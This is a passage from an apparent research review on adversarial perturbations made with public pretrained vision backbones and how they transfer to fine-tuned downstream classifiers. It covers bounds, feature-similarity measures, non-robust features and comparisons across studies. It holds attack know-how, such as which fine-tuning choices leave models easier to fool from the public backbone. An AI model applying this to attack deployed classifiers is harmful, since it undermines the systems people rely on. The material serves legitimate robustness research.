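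The generator tailors its perturbation to each image instead of using one universal pattern. When Lei and colleagues optimised a single fixed pattern for the same purpose, its average success rate over seven backbones was 35% on CIFAR10, 76% on STL10 and 9% on ANIMALS10. The generator achieved more than 99.9% on all three.

With a fixed pattern, a targeted attack is harder than an untargeted one. The pattern has to move every image to the same place in feature space, wherever the image started, while an untargeted pattern only has to move each image far enough away. The experiment may overstate the difficulty because it removed the generator as well as the tailoring to each image. Using a generator to produce one pattern, as AdvEncoder does, might have worked better.

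Lei and colleagues also tested their attack on separately trained backbones, which most of these studies did not do. They trained generators on four CIFAR10 backbones and used each to attack eight others, pretrained with different methods. The targeted success rate averaged 73% across the 32 results and ranged from 4% to nearly 100%.

That is far above the maximum of 10% that *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* reported for targeted attacks between separate networks. So most of the near-perfect success on the attacker's own backbone doesn't depend on the target sharing its weights. But the networks here shared an architecture and a pretraining dataset, which may explain much of the transfer.

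The attack also worked on CLIP, a larger model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images, so success did not depend on the backbone being small. The success rate on CLIP ranged from 68% to 100%, similar to the averages for the smaller models. The developer had again left the backbone unchanged.

### Unchanged and fine-tuned backbones

Only Ban and Dong fine-tuned the backbone in their main tests.

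| Source | Prepared in advance | Aim | Backbone in main tests | Tests with the backbone fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban and Dong | one pattern | any wrong answer | fine-tuned | all |
| *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* | one pattern or patch | any wrong answer | unchanged | classifiers from one pretraining method |
| Lei and colleagues | generator | the threat image's class | unchanged | six of the ten backbones |

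Results can be compared directly only for the targeted attack. Lei and colleagues fine-tuned six backbones on STL10 and attacked them with generators trained on the original backbones. The table shows averages over three sets of attacker images.

| Pretraining method | Targeted success, unchanged (%) | Targeted success, fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SupCon | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SimCLR | 100.0 | 99.8 |
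| NNCLR | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| ReSSL | 99.6 | 84.3 |
| SwAV | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| VIbCReg | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Fine-tuning clearly weakened the attack only for ReSSL. But the test covered only the six of the ten backbones on which the attack had already been most successful on STL10. On one of the four left out, pretrained with W-MSE, the attack averaged only 69% even before fine-tuning. STL10 is also an easy test for the attack, since it has only 5,000 labelled training images and shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR10, the pretraining dataset.

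Papers on defences nonetheless tend to assume that perturbations survive fine-tuning. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026), for example, assumes in its threat model that untargeted perturbations work on every downstream task and remain effective after fine-tuning. This is a sensible worst case for testing a defence, but Ban and Dong's pattern for the ResNet-101 did not meet this assumption on SVHN or CIFAR10.

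## Does the attack survive because fine-tuning changes the network so little?

The small size of the changes to the network explains much of the transfer, but not all of it. The explanation holds exactly when only the head is tuned, because the backbone does not change. After full fine-tuning, the weights are usually closer to the pretrained weights than independently trained weights would be, but the features in the later layers can change a great deal. Keeping a fine-tuned model close to its pretrained weights or features usually makes the attack more successful, and pushing it away from them makes targeted attacks much less successful.

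### How much of the displacement survives

When a perturbation is small enough, the feature displacement is almost proportional to it. Let J be the Jacobian of the backbone at image x, a table with one row per feature and one column per pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which that feature rises as that pixel value rises. Then

f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ Jδ

Suppose fine-tuning changes J to J + E. The same perturbation now displaces the features by about (J + E)δ, and

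‖(J + E)δ‖ ≥ ‖Jδ‖ − ‖E‖ ‖δ‖

Here ‖Jδ‖ and ‖δ‖ are lengths, and ‖E‖ is the largest factor by which E can stretch any perturbation. Fine-tuning can therefore cancel at most ‖E‖‖δ‖ of the displacement.

Under head-only tuning, E is zero, so the whole displacement survives and only the new head's weights determine whether the answer changes. If the backbone is also tuned, the bound guarantees that some displacement survives only if ‖E‖ is smaller than ‖Jδ‖/‖δ‖, the factor by which the pretrained backbone amplifies this perturbation. Attackers choose δ to make that factor large, so an adversarial perturbation should survive changes to J that would exceed the backbone's response to random noise. But E can be large even when each layer changes only a little, as in the gradient formula of Xia and colleagues.

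### A worked example

Suppose a backbone outputs two features and a head computes one score from them, where a positive score means the classification is correct. A clean image has features (2, 1) and the head's weights are (1, 1), so the score is 3. A perturbation shifts the features by (−3, −1) to (−1, 0), so the score falls to −1 and the attack succeeds.

If fine-tuning shrinks the displacement to a fraction s of its original size and changes nothing else, the score under attack is 3 − 4s, so the attack fails when s is below 3/4.

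A head with weights (−1, 3) gives the clean image a score of 1. The displacement adds 3 − 3 = 0, so the attack leaves the score at 1 even though the backbone is unchanged and the displacement is at full size.

The length of the displacement is also an unreliable guide when fine-tuning changes its direction. If (−3, −1) becomes (−2.5, −0.4), the displacement keeps 80% of its length, but the original head gives a score of 0.1 and the attack fails. Fine-tuning can also move the clean image further from the decision boundary. If the clean features become (3, 2), the clean score is 5, and the full displacement only lowers it to 1.

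Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, prove a general result for linear heads. The answer for image x cannot change if the displacement is shorter than

min over j ≠ y of (score_y − score_j) / ‖W_y − W_j‖

where y is the class the classifier picks for the clean image and W_y is that class's row of weights. For the single score in the example, this limit is the clean score divided by the length of the weight list. With weights (1, 1) it is 2.12, and the displacement has a length of 3.16, so the theorem gives no protection and the attack does succeed. With weights (−1, 3) the limit is only 0.32. The displacement is ten times longer and still has no effect. So a short displacement is certainly harmless, while a long one may or may not do harm.

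A second theorem gives an upper bound on how much an attack can raise the loss, based on the sizes of the displacement and the head's weights. When Nern and colleagues tested it on six combinations of backbone and downstream dataset, the bound was between 12 and 55 times the actual rise. They also retrained the heads with a penalty on large weights. For one backbone on CIFAR-10, this cut the rise in loss from 0.74 to 0.46 without changing the backbone, and so without reducing the displacement. Their backbones were pretrained on adversarial examples, so the exact ratios may not apply to backbones pretrained without them.

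### How far the weights move

The argument needs E to be small, but most studies measure something easier, such as the distance between the weights before and after fine-tuning. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, adapted an ImageNet model to four kinds of image. They also trained the same architecture on each from random weights. The table gives the straight-line distance between the full sets of weights. (The original caption calls these feature distances, but the text describes distances between weights.)

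| Downstream images | Fine-tuned to pretrained | Trained from scratch to pretrained | Between two fine-tuned copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 237 | 598 | 200 |
| Clip art | 157 | 812 | 178 |
| Quick sketches | 195 | 785 | 219 |
| Photographs | 165 | 797 | 193 |

The fine-tuned models ended up between a fifth and two fifths as far from the pretrained model as the models trained from scratch did. The comparison probably overstates the difference, because reordering a network's neurons changes the distance without changing what the network computes, so two separately trained networks can be far apart for that reason alone.

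Neyshabur and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuned models share a basin, a region of weights in which the loss stays low. They took two models with weights Θ₁ and Θ₂ and measured the performance of the blends

(1 − λ)Θ₁ + λΘ₂

for values of λ from 0 to 1. Between two fine-tuned copies performance did not drop, and some of the blends did slightly better than either end. Between two models trained from scratch it dropped sharply, even when both had started from the same random weights. The fine-tuned copies also made more of the same mistakes as each other.

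The test doesn't establish that models in one basin have the same adversarial examples. It measures performance on clean images, which can stay high while the Jacobian changes. It also compares fine-tuned copies with each other, not with the pretrained model, which has no head for the downstream task.

How far the weights move also depends on the task. *TLDChoiceNet* (2026) tracked this distance during fine-tuning and found that it was smaller when the pretraining images resembled the downstream ones. If distance matters, an attack should work best on tasks close to the original one, and the results of Chin and colleagues fit this. Against fully fine-tuned classifiers, their attack succeeded on 89% of images for dog breeds, where the photographs come from ImageNet, and on 14% for flowers. The two tasks also differ in other ways, including the number of training images per class.

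Adapters seem to move the weights less than full fine-tuning does, though the recent figures come from language models. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning with low-rank adapters moved the weights about a seventh as far as the same training applied to the whole network. *NormTune* (2026) found a similar gap for three kinds of adapter on reasoning tasks, with the widest gap in the early layers. If vision models behave the same way, the smaller change would help explain why adapters offered so little protection in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*. Weight distance is still a rough guide, because a small change to the weights can change the features a lot.

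### How far the features move

The usual measure of change in the features is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. The researcher feeds the same images to both networks and records one layer's features in two tables, X and Y, with one row per image. After subtracting each column's average,

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is now the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A value of 1 means that the two sets of features match apart from a rotation or an overall change of scale. A value near 0 means that they have almost nothing in common by this measure.

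For a 50-layer network and chest X-rays, Neyshabur and colleagues report these values:

| Networks compared | First layer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned and pretrained | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Two fine-tuned copies | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Fine-tuned and trained from scratch | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

In the last block, the network fine-tuned on X-rays was no more similar to its own pretrained model than to a network trained from scratch. The claim that fine-tuning hardly changes the network is therefore wrong here, although the weights stayed comparatively close to their pretrained values. X-rays are a severe test because they look so unlike ImageNet photographs, and the table doesn't include the same comparison for networks fine-tuned on photographs.

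Later measurements also mostly show that the last layers change most. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) adapted vision models with only a few labelled images. Full fine-tuning changed the weights only slightly, yet CKA in layers 9 to 11 was much lower than with low-rank adapters. The first layer stayed similar under both methods.

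*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compared two versions of a robot-control model, one of them fine-tuned to produce continuous movements, and found most of the change in the final third of the backbone. The comparison used features averaged over 50 images, which can hide large changes on individual images. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) also found the largest changes near the output in four language models.

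There is at least one exception. *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (2026) fine-tuned a model that reads images and text to judge floodwater depth. CKA was lowest in the middle of the model's 40 decoder layers, falling to 0.395 at layer 17. The amount of change also varies by task. In the text experiments of *SliceFine* (2025), larger updates barely changed the final layer's features on two tasks but noticeably changed the upper layers on two others.

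These results mostly favour attacks on early layers, such as Ban and Dong's.

### Similar features can hide different Jacobians

CKA is only indirect evidence about E. Researchers compute it from ordinary images, while an attack depends on how the features respond when the image changes in an unusual direction. Fine-tuning could leave the features of every ordinary image unchanged, so that CKA is 1, and still make an attack fail by removing the response to its particular perturbation. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) warns more generally that layers can encode different features despite high CKA, or related features despite low CKA.

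The attack can work even when E is large. Suppose fine-tuning reversed the sign of every feature, so that f′ = −f. Then E = −2J and the lower bound is negative, but the displacement is exactly as long as before. If the new head also reversed the sign of its weights, the attack would work as well as before. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proves more generally that two models whose features differ only by a rotation or reflection have the same best attack directions.

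That paper also tested attacks between pairs of models trained from different random seeds, on three kinds of data. Attacks transferred 98% of the time where the two models' features were arranged most similarly, 33% in an intermediate case, and 5% where they were arranged least similarly. The kind of data also differed between these cases, so this is a correlation, but it suggests that the arrangement of the features matters more than their exact values.

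There is a version of the bound that avoids the Jacobian altogether. Write m(x) for the distance ‖f′(x) − f(x)‖ that fine-tuning moves the features of image x. Then

‖f′(x + δ) − f′(x)‖ ≥ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ − m(x) − m(x + δ)

The bound holds for perturbations of any size and for any network, however nonlinear. It depends on both m(x) and m(x + δ), the movement on the altered images, but the studies above compare features on ordinary images, which gives information only about m(x). The bound can be very pessimistic, because if fine-tuning shifts the features of both images by the same amount, the shift cancels and the displacement doesn't change.

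### Directions that fine-tuning leaves alone

A large E does no harm to the attack if it acts in directions that the perturbation doesn't use. Kumar and colleagues worked out which directions change in a simple linear model, where the features are Bx for some table of weights B and the head is a list of weights v. The Jacobian of this backbone is B itself. Each small step of training changes B by a multiple of

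Σ rᵢ v xᵢᵀ

where the sum runs over the training images xᵢ and rᵢ is the model's current error on image i. Applied to a perturbation δ, this gives

Σ rᵢ v (xᵢ · δ)

If the perturbation δ is orthogonal to every training image, all the products xᵢ · δ are zero, so fine-tuning does not change the displacement Bδ, no matter how long it runs or how much B changes in other directions. For any other perturbation, fine-tuning changes only the displacement produced by the part in the span of the training images.

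That span can be small. Five thousand colour images of 224 by 224 pixels span at most 5,000 of the 150,528 possible directions, or about 3%. A developer with little data would leave most directions untouched, and an attacker would have a good chance of using them without knowing which they are.

An important part of the argument fails for real vision networks. The first layer of a typical ResNet applies the same weights to every 7 by 7 patch of the image, each of which contains only 147 numbers. A few thousand photographs contain enough different patches to cover all 147 directions, so fine-tuning can change that layer's response to any perturbation. The theory makes it plausible that fine-tuning changes the network's responses to some perturbations much less than others, but it doesn't show that adversarial perturbations are among those it affects less.

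Kumar and colleagues checked part of the prediction on real networks. Full fine-tuning changed the features of images like the training data more than the features of other kinds of images. When they trained the head first and then the whole network, both sets of features changed 10 to 100 times less. This recipe improves accuracy, so developers have good reason to use it, but the Jacobian argument suggests that it would also make attacks from the public model more effective. Kumar and colleagues did not run any attacks to test this.

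### Larger perturbations

If fine-tuning only shrinks the displacement, the attacker can compensate with a larger perturbation budget. In the worked example, halving the displacement makes the attack fail, but doubling the perturbation would restore it if the backbone were linear.

*SW-ProxyCE* (2026) offers a rough test using brain recordings. It applied perturbations computed on public models to private classifiers built from those models. At the smallest budget, the head-only classifiers scored 34.7% on average, with every class weighted equally. The fully fine-tuned classifiers scored higher, at 42.7%, even with four times that budget. If displacement was proportional to the budget and the classifiers were otherwise alike, less than about a quarter of the useful displacement would have survived full fine-tuning.

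Probably neither condition holds exactly. The fully fine-tuned classifiers may have been more accurate before the attack, and large perturbations can move the input into a region where the network's Jacobian is different. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that full fine-tuning barely changes the network's response to an attack.

### Experiments that change the distance

Chin and colleagues compared 25 models, trained with five methods on five datasets, and found that attacks tended to succeed less often on models further from the pretrained one. This held for distance in both weights and features. But the training method and the dataset could each affect both distance and attack success, so the correlation alone cannot show that moving the model away from the pretrained one caused the attacks to fail.

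Two of the methods come closer to testing this experimentally. L2-SP fine-tunes all the layers but penalises the weights for moving away from their pretrained values. DELTA instead penalises changes to the network's features on the training images. The table gives attack success against a ResNet-18 on images it classified correctly before the attack. It also includes a version of DELTA that starts from random weights.

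| Training method | Average success (%) | Range over datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Head-only tuning | 92.1 | 86.4–96.5 |
| DELTA | 74.3 | 43.7–95.7 |
| L2-SP | 64.0 | 16.8–94.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 56.5 | 14.1–89.4 |
| DELTA from random weights | 31.8 | 7.3–60.8 |
| No pretraining | 5.5 | 3.0–6.7 |

Penalising changes to the features made the attack more successful on all five datasets. Penalising changes to the weights did so on four and made almost no difference on the fifth. This is much better evidence than the correlation, because the starting weights and the data stayed the same and only the method changed.

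The models with no pretraining also provide an independent comparison, which many studies lack. Perturbations of up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 are easy to see, and the linear approximation probably fails at that size. Yet they rarely fooled the models with no pretraining, so most of the attack's success on the fine-tuned models came from those models' link to the pretrained one.

Wang and colleagues ran the opposite experiment by retraining their face classifier with a penalty whenever its features differed from the pretrained model's by less than a set amount. Accuracy on clean images fell from 98.55% to 95.69%. The success rate of targeted attacks fell from 92.6% to 30.9%, but that of untargeted attacks fell only from 100% to 91.5%. The iris classifier showed a similar pattern, with targeted success falling to 12.6% and untargeted success staying at 94.8%, although that classifier was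 also very sensitive to noise.

The face result makes sense if the displacement survives but no longer points in the intended direction, which weakens an untargeted attack much less than a targeted one. Distance therefore does not protect a model equally well against targeted and untargeted attacks.

Wang and colleagues also found that a fully fine-tuned model was almost as vulnerable as one with only its head trained. Following a public tutorial for telling ants from bees, they trained the whole network for 25 passes at a learning rate of 0.001. Targeted attacks succeeded 87.4% of the time, compared with 88.0% when they trained only the head. They suggest that the weights had hardly moved, but don't report how far. With only two classes, any wrong answer is also the target, so targeted attacks were much easier here than in their flower experiment, where 1.1% succeeded.

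More training does not always weaken the attack. Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned two speech models on Polish and tested them at intervals. Between 30 and 1,000 hours of training data, the word error rate under attack fell by only 4 to 5 percentage points, to about 82%. Most of the change to the weights may have happened in the first 30 hours, but we can't tell without a measure of how far the weights moved. In Ban and Dong's one run on STL10, longer fine-tuning made the classifier easier to fool. If the weights kept moving away from the pretrained model during that run, distance alone cannot explain the result.

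DELTA started from random weights poses a different problem for the argument. Its clean accuracy was within about two points of ordinary DELTA's on every dataset, but attacks succeeded against it less than half as often on average. Chin and colleagues suggest that matching features on a small training set makes the two networks alike only around those images. The features can match at x while their Jacobians differ, so that they respond differently to δ.

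But 31.8% is still nearly six times the rate for models with no pretraining, even though these networks inherited none of the pretrained weights. Chin and colleagues then made the networks match the pretrained features less closely by randomly dropping features during training and averaging weights from different points in the run, and average attack success fell to 6.9%. Both techniques may have changed the networks in other ways, but the simplest explanation is that learning to imitate the pretrained features was enough to pass on part of the vulnerability.

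## Do fine-tuned models inherit fragile features from pretraining?

Fine-tuned models probably do inherit fragile features from pretraining. Perturbations made on an ImageNet model do much more damage to models fine-tuned from it than to models trained from scratch on the same task. Two studies found opposite results on whether fine-tuned models are also easier to fool in general. If fine-tuned models do inherit fragile features, attacks may transfer partly because those features also help classify ordinary images, and not only because fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly.

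### Useful patterns that break easily

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that ordinary images contain patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people. A network trained only for accuracy uses any pattern that helps, whether the shape of an ear or a texture too faint to see. An attacker can change the texture without changing the ear.

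They define a feature as any function φ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry something looks. Each number in a backbone's output is a feature in this sense. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and φ is zero on average. The feature is useful if

average of y · φ(x) > 0

and robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the worst permitted perturbation of each image:

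average of [ min over δ of y · φ(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful, but its second average is below zero. For example, if the first average is 0.3 and an attacker can shift φ by 0.5 on any image, the second is −0.2, so under attack the feature points to the wrong class on average.

This would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks that share no weights. If both networks learned similar non-robust features from similar images, a perturbation that reverses those features in one will tend to reverse them in the other.

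### Learning from wrong labels

The main evidence comes from an experiment in which every training label looks wrong:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training image, choose a new class t and use targeted PGD to make the classifier predict t.
3. Label the altered image t. A person might now see a photograph of a dog labelled "cat".
4. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered images and their new labels.
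5. Test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

Ilyas and colleagues chose t at random in one version. In the other, t was always the class after the true one in the list, so every dog got the same wrong label. They used CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet grouped into nine broad classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy (%) | ImageNet subset test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
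| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, next class as label | 43.7 | 64.4 |

If the perturbations only exploited quirks of the first classifier, the second would have learned nothing from them about ordinary images. The last row is the most convincing because the visible content of the training images is misleading. A network that learned to recognise the shape of a dog would mislabel dogs in the test. This network still classified 43.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. With random labels, the perturbations may also add a little visible evidence for the new class, but Gabriel Goh, whose analysis the paper cites, found that this contributes little accuracy.

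To connect the result with transfer, they trained five architectures on the altered images from the last version. The first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images. Five architectures is a small sample, but another result they cite supports the same conclusion. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer, and nobody could train a good classifier on them. So some adversarial examples seem to be quirks of one model, while those that transfer are more likely to exploit features that several models have learned.

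### Do the features belong to the images?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that non-robust features are much less useful outside supervised learning. They made images that contained only the non-robust features of a supervised network, trained new networks on them in several ways, and put a linear head on each. On Tiny-ImageNet, a supervised network trained on these images reached 64.5% of the accuracy it reached with natural images. A diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, reached only 14.1%. With images made from robust features, the supervised network reached 88.0% and the diffusion model 86.1%.

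They also found that adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures, but poorly between a supervised and a contrastive network with the same architecture. The training method therefore affects what a network learns from a set of images, and two networks trained on the same images may have different weaknesses.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, put the cause inside the network instead. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Suppose one feature overlaps with others by amounts c₁, c₂ and so on, and the attacker raises those others by a₁, a₂ and so on. The first feature then changes by

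Σ aᵢcᵢ

Many tiny terms can add up to a large sum. In small artificial networks, more superposition generally made attacks more damaging, and training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. In a ResNet-18, only the effect of adversarial training on superposition could be tested, and only with an indirect measure of it.

One proposed explanation is that the relabelling experiment works because the perturbations activate overlapping combinations of useful features. If so, a fine-tuned model might inherit this overlap from its backbone, rather than a fragile pattern in the images themselves.

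### ImageNet models against models trained from scratch

*ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness* (Zhang, Sang and colleagues, 2021; published at AAAI 2023) applied the features account to fine-tuning. This group is different from the Zhang and colleagues who published the 2020 comparison. They trained ResNet-18 models in three ways (from scratch, by tuning only the head, and by full fine-tuning) on six photograph datasets and on Alphabet, a dataset they made with 26,000 training images of letters in shifted positions with added noise. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on clean images, then accuracy under a white-box attack with ten PGD steps.

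| Dataset | From scratch (%) | Head-only tuning (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.6 / 40.2 | 86.5 / 3.4 | 89.8 / 15.7 |
| NICO | 81.3 / 53.5 | 91.0 / 10.3 | 94.3 / 28.3 |
| Flowers | 61.3 / 56.0 | 88.0 / 8.2 | 92.0 / 27.9 |
| Cars | 74.5 / 53.6 | 41.9 / 0.1 | 81.3 / 18.6 |
| Food | 74.5 / 28.2 | 58.6 / 0.7 | 78.9 / 22.3 |
| CIFAR10 | 95.4 / 57.3 | 78.5 / 0.0 | 95.5 / 1.3 |
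| Alphabet | 100.0 / 99.9 | 59.6 / 0.0 | 99.9 / 2.9 |

The fully fine-tuned models did worse under attack on all seven datasets, although they were about as accurate or more accurate on clean images. Models with only the head tuned did even worse. On CIFAR10 and Alphabet, pretraining gave almost no benefit in clean accuracy and removed nearly all the robustness.

The perturbation budget was 0.5, but the paper doesn't state the pixel scale. It is probably 0 to 255, since on a 0-to-1 scale a budget of 0.5 would be enough to turn any image plain grey. If so, the changes are too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store. The table would then show how sensitive the models are, but not how well an attacker could do by submitting image files.

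The researchers also tried stronger attacks and larger budgets, and concluded that fine-tuned models were less robust by every criterion, but their figures contain two exceptions. The table gives accuracy at the same nominal budget of 0.5, first for the model trained from scratch and then for the fully fine-tuned one.

| Dataset | FGSM (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pets | 38.2 / 26.3 | 5.6 / 1.0 |
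| NICO | 51.9 / 39.0 | 13.1 / 5.6 |
| Flowers | 55.2 / 39.0 | 3.5 / 11.4 |
| Cars | 52.2 / 25.1 | 3.5 / 2.5 |
| Food | 28.9 / 12.2 | 2.5 / 0.2 |
| CIFAR10 | 63.1 / 24.5 | 18.6 / 0.4 |
| Alphabet | 99.9 / 75.8 | 99.7 / 0.0 |

The two exceptions are Flowers under AutoAttack and Food under FGSM at a budget of 2. On Food, the fine-tuned model kept 4.97% accuracy and the other model kept 4.29%.

The bigger problem is that most of the robustness of the models trained from scratch disappears under AutoAttack. On Pets, their accuracy was 40.2% under PGD and 5.6% under AutoAttack. Either the PGD attack was much too weak, or the two attacks did not really have the same budget. On five of the seven datasets, PGD also damaged the models trained from scratch slightly less than one-step FGSM did, which is another sign that it was weak. The claim that pretraining makes models more fragile is well supported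 for CIFAR10 and Alphabet. On the other five datasets, AutoAttack left both kinds of model with so little accuracy that the comparison is less informative.

### Tracing the weakness back to ImageNet

A fine-tuned model could be fragile for reasons unrelated to its pretrained weights, so Zhang, Sang and colleagues looked for the source of the fragility in three ways.

They first compared the networks' features using canonical correlation analysis, a similarity measure related to CKA. On most datasets, the fine-tuned model's features were more like those of the pretrained model than those of a model trained from scratch on the same downstream images. This shows that the fine-tuned model inherited features, but not that those features were the fragile ones.

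They then made targeted universal perturbations for the finished Alphabet models. The perturbation that made the model trained from scratch classify images as an "A" contained visible edges of the letter. The fine-tuned model's perturbation looked like noise, yet the model classified the perturbation alone as an "A" with 100% confidence. They also tested each finished model's perturbation on earlier versions of the same model. The fine-tuned model's perturbation already worked very well after the first few batches of training, before the model could have learned much from the letters.

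The third test is the most direct. It applied universal perturbations made on the original ImageNet model to downstream models that were either fine-tuned or trained from scratch. Accuracy fell sharply for the fine-tuned models and hardly at all for those trained from scratch. The paper shows this result only as a plot.

None of these tests establishes that the inherited weaknesses are non-robust features as Ilyas and colleagues define them. A universal pattern might exploit a response in the backbone that doesn't help with the downstream task. To rule this out, the researchers could have relabelled perturbed downstream images and checked whether a new model learned the task from them. The closest evidence comes from the head-only model for Alphabet. Using ImageNet features, it classified 59.6% of letters correctly, compared with about 4% for guessing, and the attack made it misclassify all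 the letters it had got right.

### Which factors matter

Zhang, Sang and colleagues found that fine-tuned models lost a larger share of their accuracy under attack when the downstream images were less like ImageNet. They measured how different the datasets were by comparing the pretrained model's features for each. On the datasets least like ImageNet, the models lost almost all their accuracy under attack.

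They also measured how steeply the features change around an image x, by searching for the altered image x′ within the budget that maximises

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞

The fraction divides the sum of the changes to all the features by the largest change to any pixel value. Averaged over Alphabet images, it was 367.4 for a backbone trained on ImageNet and 32.9 for one trained on Alphabet. A perturbation of the same size can therefore move the ImageNet backbone's features about eleven times as far, though this comparison doesn't account for the scale of the features or the weights of the head.

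Larger networks did better, with average accuracy under attack rising from 16.7% for ResNet-18 to 29.6% for the largest network tested, and clean accuracy rising from 90.2% to 93.0%. The researchers conclude that more capacity reduces the transfer of non-robust features. But they give no results for large networks trained from scratch, which may also be more robust because of their greater capacity.

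The last factor the paper tested was the difficulty of the pretraining task. It compared pretraining on ten animal classes from ImageNet with pretraining on CIFAR10, using 50,000 images in each case. On Pets, the model pretrained on ImageNet was more accurate on clean images (75.9% against 62.9%) but less accurate under attack (17.0% against 26.5%). NICO showed the same pattern. The paper attributes this to the richer content of the ImageNet photographs, but the two sources also differ in resolution, so content may not be the cause.

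### Why the 2020 study found the opposite

Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that fine-tuning made models more resistant to white-box FGSM on all five pairs of datasets. Four differences between the studies might explain the conflict.

The fine-tuned models in the later study were also less robust to FGSM, on all seven datasets at the smaller budget and six at the larger, so using a one-step attack can't be the whole explanation. It may still have made the fine-tuned models in the 2020 study look more robust than they were, since on the MNIST-to-USPS pair it did less damage than perturbations made on the pretrained model.

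The 2020 study used 32-by-32-pixel images. Neither study varied image size while holding everything else fixed, so it remains a possible cause.

The two studies used different metrics, but this is unlikely to explain why their results conflict. The 2020 study attacked only images that the model had classified correctly, while the later study reports accuracy on all images and the share of clean accuracy lost. In the later study's main PGD comparison, the fine-tuned models did worse on both measures for every dataset.

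The difference in source data seems to be the best explanation. In the 2020 experiments, each model was pretrained on data with the same classes as its downstream task, and usually on far more of it. A model could learn digits from 604,000 images and then adapt to 600 more, so pretraining worked much like extra data for the same task. An ImageNet model has instead learned to separate 1,000 classes, most of them unrelated to the downstream task.

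Both studies contain evidence that fine-tuned models inherit fragile features from pretraining. In the 2020 study, MNIST models pretrained on USPS, which looks more like MNIST, were more robust to white-box attacks than those pretrained on SVHN. Pretraining on more images also improved robustness. In the later study, models became more fragile as the downstream images became less like ImageNet.

The amount of downstream data probably matters too. When Zhang and colleagues trained MNIST models on only 50 images, accuracy under FGSM was 71.45% for the model trained from scratch and 14.04 points higher for the fine-tuned one. Reducing the data hurt the model trained from scratch much more, so fine-tuning looks best where data is scarce. In the later study, pretraining did the clearest harm on CIFAR10 and Alphabet, where models trained from scratch had enough data to reach at least 95% accuracy.

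### Fragile in general, or fragile to the same examples

Both studies find that fine-tuned models share adversarial examples with the models they came from, but they reach different conclusions about how fragile fine-tuned models are in general.

An example shows why these claims are separate. Suppose three models compute a score from two pixel values, a and b, and an attacker can change each value by 0.1 to lower the score.

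| Model | Score | Drop under its own attack | Drop under the pretrained model's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 10a | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned | 4a | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| From scratch | 10b | 1 | 0 |

The fine-tuned model is less fragile than the model trained from scratch, but of the two, only the fine-tuned model is vulnerable to the pretrained model's attack. If fine-tuning had instead produced the score 20b, the fine-tuned model would be the most fragile of all, but the pretrained model's attack would not affect it.

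Researchers must run white-box attacks on both a fine-tuned model and one trained from scratch to test general fragility. To test whether the fine-tuned model shares adversarial examples with the pretrained model, they must generate perturbations using only the pretrained model, then apply the same perturbations to inputs for the fine-tuned and from-scratch models.

| Question | Zhang and colleagues (2020) | Zhang, Sang and colleagues |
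|---|---|---|
| Is the fine-tuned model more fragile under white-box attack? | no | usually |
| Do the pretrained model's perturbations harm it more? | yes | yes |

In the 2020 study, MNIST models pretrained on USPS were more robust to white-box attacks than those pretrained on SVHN, but more vulnerable to perturbations made on the pretrained model. A developer who chooses a backbone trained on images similar to the target data may therefore get a model that is more robust in general but easier to attack using the public backbone.

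### Where the two explanations differ

Fragile features could explain why the backbone has the weakness, and the fine-tuned model could keep it because its weights stay close to their pretrained values. These explanations are compatible, but they lead to different predictions about some experiments.

| Experiment | If transfer depends on close weights | If it depends on useful features |
|---|---|---|
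| Fine-tune for a very long time | it fades as the weights move away | it lasts while the features still predict the new labels |
| Attack from a separately trained backbone with the same pretraining data | it is no better than between unrelated models | it is often successful |
| Distil the backbone into a network with fresh weights | it mostly disappears | it survives if the new network learns the same features |
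| Fine-tune on a task for which the fragile features are useless | it lasts if the weights barely move | it fades as training stops using them |

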